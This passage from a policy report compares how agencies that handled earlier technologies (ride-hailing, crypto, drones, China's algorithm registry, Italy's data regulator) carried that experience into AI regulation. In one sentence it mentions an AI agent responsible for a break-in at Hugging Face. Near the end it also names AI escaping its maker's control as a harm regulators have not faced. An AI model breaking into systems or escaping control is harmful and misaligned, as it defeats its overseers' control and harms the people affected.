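Legislators who sponsor AI laws mostly cite social media as the mistake they want to avoid. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who has since co-sponsored several AI bills, said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and failed to act. Similar statements about ride-hailing or crypto are hard to find. The social media lesson is what May calls social learning, because it concerns the harm of waiting and offers little guidance on which rules to write.

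State legislators also brought practical experience from social media bills to AI bills. Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, had earlier sponsored the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Before his AI bill, Fiefia sponsored Utah's Digital Choice Act, which lets people move their data between social networks.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, had the most relevant experience of preemption. The Justice Department sued California in 2018 over his net neutrality law, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. The state won because the federal regulator had given up its authority over net neutrality and so could not stop states from regulating it. The executive order on AI could lead to a similar dispute, and California's lawyers have already argued the question once.

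City officials learned from their fights over ride-hailing. Mayor de Blasio dropped his proposed cap on Uber's cars in 2015 after the company campaigned against it, but New York's council passed a cap in 2018. City staff could apply what they had learned from the first defeat because state law had exempted the city from preemption. The same persistence would have achieved nothing in Texas, where state law preempts city rules on ride-hailing.

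Some of the money on the pro-regulation side came from the AI industry. WYSU (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First, it said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation and that it did not want to sit on the sidelines. This complicates the idea of an industry learning to beat its regulators. Unlike the ride-hailing companies that lobbied the states, AI companies are split, and some now use their political skill to support state laws. If Anthropic's interests changed, much of that support could disappear.

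Timing may explain companies' lobbying success more than skill does. The Information reports that ride-hailing companies had won protective laws in more than 40 legislatures by the time cities began to respond to ride-hailing traffic. According to *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford thesis, labour groups needed years to answer, and new laws only recently gave hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights. California and New York, however, passed frontier AI laws before the industry had secured preemption, so its lobbyists have to persuade Congress to remove existing protections.

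## Comparisons across technologies and countries

When New York made its financial regulator responsible for frontier AI, the department had fee income, a large crypto unit, a leader who knew the industry and a supportive governor. Its history alone can't show which of these mattered, but comparing it with other agencies can rule out some explanations. For example, a permanent unit isn't enough if another agency had one and still didn't apply its experience to AI, and steady funding isn't essential if an agency applied its experience without it.

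It can't do much more than that, because there are only about ten cases. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in sixteen ways, so at least six combinations have no example. The cases are also the well-known ones, because researchers and journalists write about agencies that did something conspicuous. An agency that learned a little from regulating scooters and then lost that knowledge rarely gets a case study. We also can't observe how the FAA would have developed without drones, so any skill it shows with AI may come from its decades of certifying aircraft.

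The closest available comparison is between two agencies with similar jobs, only one of which went through an earlier technology fight. California and New York will come fairly close to this in 2027. Their frontier AI laws overlap heavily, but an emergency office will run California's and a former crypto regulator will run New York's. New York's fee and shorter reporting deadline could also explain a difference in results.

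No published study appears to measure whether capacity from earlier technology fights transfers to advanced AI. The closest work traces how rules developed or draws lessons from other industries. A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could give the same flawed safety framework to crypto examiners, officials with no regulatory background and machine learning engineers, and count the flaws each group found.

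### China's algorithm registry

The best evidence that regulatory capacity accumulates comes from China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, built a registry for one kind of algorithm and later extended it to several others.

China's push to regulate recommendation algorithms began in 2017, when the Communist Party turned against Toutiao, a ByteDance news app whose algorithm chose what each reader saw. The party thought such apps threatened its control over which stories people read. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, created the registry, required platforms to promote approved content, and gave users the right to switch recommendations off. Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated images, audio, video and text) followed in November 2022 and used the same registry.

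ChatGPT came out five days later. The new rules technically covered much of what it did, but officials thought them inadequate, since labels that help people spot fake videos do little about a chatbot's false answers. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final measures took effect that August. They also required developers to file. By comparison, the FAA took more than four years to write its first general drone rule.

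Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that this series of narrow rules gave regulators reusable tools and technical know-how. The registry, which he calls "regulatory scaffolding", is a standard disclosure form that officials can adjust and write into the next regulation. CAC officials reportedly understood few of the technical details when they first met companies about their filings, and company staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. Sheehan regards such meetings as awkward but probably necessary, because officials find out what they don't know and can then train or hire people to fill the gaps.

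Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, cite China's early attempts to control the internet and social media as a precedent. Those attempts also looked clumsy, and many observers called them futile, but officials learned how the industry worked and tightened the rules until they had the control they wanted. This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's account of prior knowledge, except that the CAC learned by making companies explain themselves.

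### What a developer has to do

The process for a company with a new chatbot, as Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, describe it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The company works out whether the rules apply. They cover services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", which the regulations never define. In practice, that means every AI service open to the public.
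2. It files its business licence, the record for its website or app, and the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm.
3. It describes the algorithm and uploads a security self-assessment. The CAC has templates for seven types of algorithm, so a recommendation system has to address manipulation of users, while a generative one has to address national security and misinformation.
4. It explains where in the product people encounter the algorithm, how many use it each month and how it protects minors.
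5. For a large model, it also hands over its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local CAC officials then test the model and consult the company, sometimes over several rounds, although no regulation explicitly provides for this stage.
6. If officials are satisfied, the company receives a filing number. It has to report changes within ten working days.

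Launching without a filing number is illegal, and some app stores refuse new apps that lack one. Companies can also be rewarded for filing. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

A generative product usually needs two filings, one for its algorithms with the central CAC and another for the AI service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, so the figures for the two overlap. The algorithm registry published its first 30 entries in August 2022. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations as of November 2025. Nearly 88 percent of the entries concerned generative AI, which barely figured in officials' plans when they designed the registry for news feeds.

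The separate list of generative AI services had 748 entries at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, it had 1,245 entries, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already on the list, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The new entries included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion, a category for which China wrote separate rules in 2026. The list grew by 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

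### How much the Chinese case proves

The registry fits all three links better than any American example, but what was being regulated hardly changed. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes the recommendation rules as much about the internet as about AI, and they borrowed many parts from older rules on online content. The CAC went from regulating what algorithms promote to regulating what they write, and many of the regulated companies were the same. Filing with the authorities (*beian*) is also a long-standing practice in Chinese administration. As with California's limousine permits, the regulator might have had much of the tool ready without the earlier dispute.

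Controlling content is also very different from preventing a catastrophe. A list of blocked keywords can stop a chatbot from discussing a banned subject, but it doesn't help an official judge whether a model could break into a power company's network. China's 2025 safety standard does require companies to audit training data and monitor a model after release, which is closer to what preventing a catastrophe requires. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules don't cover AI agents, the kind of system responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. In 2023, Sheehan questioned whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content.

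However, the CAC can stop a company from launching a model, which New York's AI office can't do. If Chinese officials wanted to add a test for dangerous capabilities, they would already have the form, the filing office and the sanction, but they would still need people able to run the test.

Nobody outside the government knows how well officials do the work they already have. Pi and colleagues chose not to assess whether the registry is effective, and they could not see how officials check filings or whether there are enough officials to do it. The public versions of the filings don't show how well officials check them. According to Weibo's, the algorithm for its list of hot topics adds up measures of search, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could have guessed this. DeepSeek appeared in the registry seven months before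 it became famous, so officials had the company's name early, but an entry doesn't show how capable a model is.

One enforcement campaign suggests that the lists miss many AI products. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the campaign's first stage had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number on the two generative AI lists that October. The campaign may have counted small tools that didn't need to file, so the gap is only suggestive.

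Politics also explains some of the registry's growth. A hobbyist persuaded an American court to strike down the FAA's drone register, but a Chinese company has little prospect of doing the same to a CAC rule. Chinese companies still have influence. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the final rules on generative AI were much milder than the draft. But the companies have no higher legislature that would take the subject away from the regulator, which is how American ride-hailing companies beat the cities.

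Britain also has a register, where government departments publish details of the algorithms they use, but it has barely grown beyond its original purpose. It became compulsory for central government in 2024 and held about eighty records by 2025. No regulator checks the entries, and departments that ignore the requirement face no formal penalty. One record, for a police tool that estimates the risk of domestic abuse, included a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. Three years later, nobody had added the assessment or noted that the project was on hold. The two registers differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause, but it suggests that a register is much easier to extend when filing is a condition of doing business.

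China's earlier AI regulations have also not yet led to the general AI law that Sheehan expected. The State Council put such a law in its legislative plan in 2023, but China still hasn't enacted one. In July, the government's planning agency again talked of speeding it up.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

European data protection authorities instead applied a general law to a new technology without waiting for new rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers anyone who handles personal data, whether for telemarketing or for training a chatbot.

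On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. Few regulators have changed a leading AI product so quickly.

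The penalties took much longer. The Garante reached its final decision in November 2024 and announced it in December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine on generative AI, for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling users too little, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign on how the company trains its models.

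The Court of Rome suspended the Italian authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ruling also cancelled the media campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that lists the ruling among its client successes. The court held that the authority had no right to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company of the accusations (PPC Land, 2026).

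Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no base in the European Union when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, began its investigation, so any national authority could act. By the time the Garante finished, 19 months after its first order, OpenAI had set up a base in Ireland. The Garante would have been in a stronger position if it had decided within a year.

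The Garante has kept working on AI. Its report on 2025 covers companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in schools, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026). In July 2026 the Garante fined the maker of the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, about one percent of the fine it lost, over its handling of data, including children's, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The same month, the European board of national authorities issued guidance on collecting web data for generative AI, so some of what those authorities learned is now in common rules.

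Italy's experience suggests that general powers work well for a fast first response but less well in a long dispute. The case also concerned privacy, which the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, understood well. The Garante did not have to judge what ChatGPT could be used to do.

### Lessons from medicines, banks and carbon

*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares AI with medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, which the UK has regulated for much longer. It draws on commissioned studies, interviews and workshops for each of the three. Davies and Smakman recommend independent regulators with statutory powers and secure funding, tests that companies don't set for themselves, and monitoring after a product goes on sale. They also think the UK should build on bodies it already has, including its AI testing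 institute.

The history of medicines and banking regulation gives little support to the idea that regulating one technology prepares a regulator for another. Poisonings from a liquid antibiotic led to the American drug law of 1938, the thalidomide scandal led to Britain's Medicines Act of 1968, and banking supervision expanded after the crash of 2007–8. In both industries, regulators gained their powers because of failures in their own field, much as Birkland found for oil spills and aviation.

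Climate policy is the exception. The Climate Change Act of 2008 aimed to prevent harm that had mostly not happened yet, and it used an existing environmental regulator and data collection systems. But these came from earlier environmental work, which was closely related to climate. The Act also passed during a rare agreement between the parties. That agreement has since broken down, which has weakened the system the Act created.

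Experience in the same field doesn't guarantee good regulation either. Britain's Financial Services Authority had supervised banks for years before the 2008 crash and had acquired a reputation for "tick-box" compliance. The government later abolished it and divided its work among more specialised bodies. The regulator seems to have fallen into a competency trap even though it had not moved to a new field.

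Some findings on drug monitoring should worry AI regulators. Doctors, patients and companies fail to report about 90 percent of harmful drug reactions in Britain. Companies were late to finish or never finished 47 percent of the follow-up studies that European regulators required for cancer drugs. These gaps exist even though medicines agencies have far more power and experience than any AI office, and medicines cause thousands of visible cases of harm a year.

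Davies and Smakman were looking for lessons, so they didn't try to measure whether anyone had applied those lessons. They chose industries that people already compared with AI, and they include no new regulator that failed and disappeared. Their findings on funding are still useful here. Industry fees protect a regulator from annual budget fights, but some of their interviewees thought that fees also give companies leverage over it. New York's AI office may be more exposed to this leverage than a drug agency with hundreds of applicants.

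### The case for old law

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the most durable legal tools are general ones, such as negligence, fraud and contract law, and that laws written for a particular technology age badly. He would therefore probably not look to agencies for lasting regulatory capacity.

His best example is the elevator. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in New York in the 1850s, but the first department store to install a passenger elevator still removed it because customers wouldn't ride. Courts handled accidents under ordinary negligence law, asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures passed more specific rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people. Push-button elevators have made both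 rules pointless, but the duty of reasonable care still applies.

Dickinson gives several reasons to expect the same with AI. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop, the largest companies have the most influence over rules written for their industry, and procedure slows agencies down when they update their rules. Some of the earlier cases support him. Robotaxi companies needed exemptions from an inspection that includes the driver's mirrors, and ride-hailing companies helped draft the state laws that governed them. Dickinson also writes that "fraud is still fraud", and the SEC's lawyers found this to be true when they turned from fake tokens to fake AI.

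Dickinson's argument is weaker on catastrophic risk. Courts became good at handling elevator cases because elevators kept injuring people one or two at a time, often enough to fill a legal treatise that needed a second edition within nine years. Negligence law also works mainly by making someone pay afterwards. A company that had caused thousands of deaths could not pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should. General laws also have gaps, since some criminal statutes depend on a human's intent. Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law, and an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon seems a fair candidate.

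### The cases side by side

The table covers the agencies with a history before AI and, for comparison, the technology companies. It leaves out the British and American testing bodies, which had no earlier fight to learn from.

| Who | Earlier work | Did it create capacity? | Did the capacity last? | Did it work on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Department of Financial Services | Crypto | Yes, mostly after 2021 | Mostly | Fees, registration and reporting carried over; no results before 2027 |
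| SEC | Crypto | Yes | Partly; a smaller unit since 2025 | Yes, on fraud by firms that sell or advertise AI |
| State attorneys general in New York and California | Crypto and ride-hailing lawsuits | Yes, in litigation | Probably | Untested on frontier AI |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Ride-hailing | Yes | Yes, largely in rules and files | Partly, on robotaxis |
| Los Angeles and San Francisco transport agencies | Scooters | Yes, quickly | Yes | No; state law kept their tools away from robotaxis |
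| San Francisco's Office of Emerging Technology | Scooters | A new office | Little public sign of activity | No |
| FAA | Drones | Yes, slowly | Partly | Little sign of it in the agency's AI plan |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Recommendation algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes, on AI-generated content |
| Italy's data protection authority | Privacy cases | Yes | Yes | The first order did; a court annulled the fine |
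| Technology companies and their lobbyists | Ride-hailing and crypto | Yes | Yes, in statutes and careers | Used widely, with poor results so far |

Regulatory experience seems to help most when the new subject is closely related to the old one. The SEC, the CAC and California's utilities commission all reused their experience on an AI version of a problem they already handled. But a closely related subject isn't enough. State law kept scooter officials from applying their extensive knowledge of tracking vehicles on city streets to robotaxis. New York's financial regulator is a partial exception, since crypto is very different from frontier models, but the procedures it carried over depend very little on the subject.

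Continuous funding doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. San Francisco's scooter programme had permit fees every year, but its experience wasn't applied to AI, while the SEC brought AI cases with a smaller unit. Money probably matters earlier, for building and keeping a staff, as it did for New York's crypto unit. The evidence is thin, though, because several of these agencies, including the CAC, don't publish what they spend on the relevant staff.

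Permanent units do worse than one might expect. The FAA's drone office seems to have had little part in the agency's AI plan, and San Francisco's Office of Emerging Technology had no authority over robotaxis. In the cases that went better, the lasting result was often a tool or body of law that any competent official could use, such as the Chinese registry or the fraud statutes. A specialist unit may even keep knowledge from spreading, because its staff are busy with their own technology.

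An agency's general legal powers are about as closely associated with the transfer of regulatory capacity to AI as the similarity of its earlier work. The SEC, the Garante and California's commission could all act on AI products under existing laws, and the CAC could write its own rules for a category it had never defined. Scooter officials had no comparable power over robotaxis. The FAA is a counterexample, since it has broad authority over aircraft software but has so far produced mainly a plan. Anyone scoring these cases also knows how they turned out, which makes it easy to find a pattern.

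The two best-supported conditions, general legal powers and a subject close to the agency's earlier work, are hard to tell apart. They usually occur together because a law applies most easily to a new technology when the new problem resembles the old one. Both conditions also stop applying at about the same point. The successful agencies dealt with AI as a source of fraud, forbidden content or traffic, problems they had seen before in other forms. None of the earlier disputes involved judging whether a product could help someone make a weapon or escape its maker's control, and the general laws that might cover such harms mostly apply after the damage is done.
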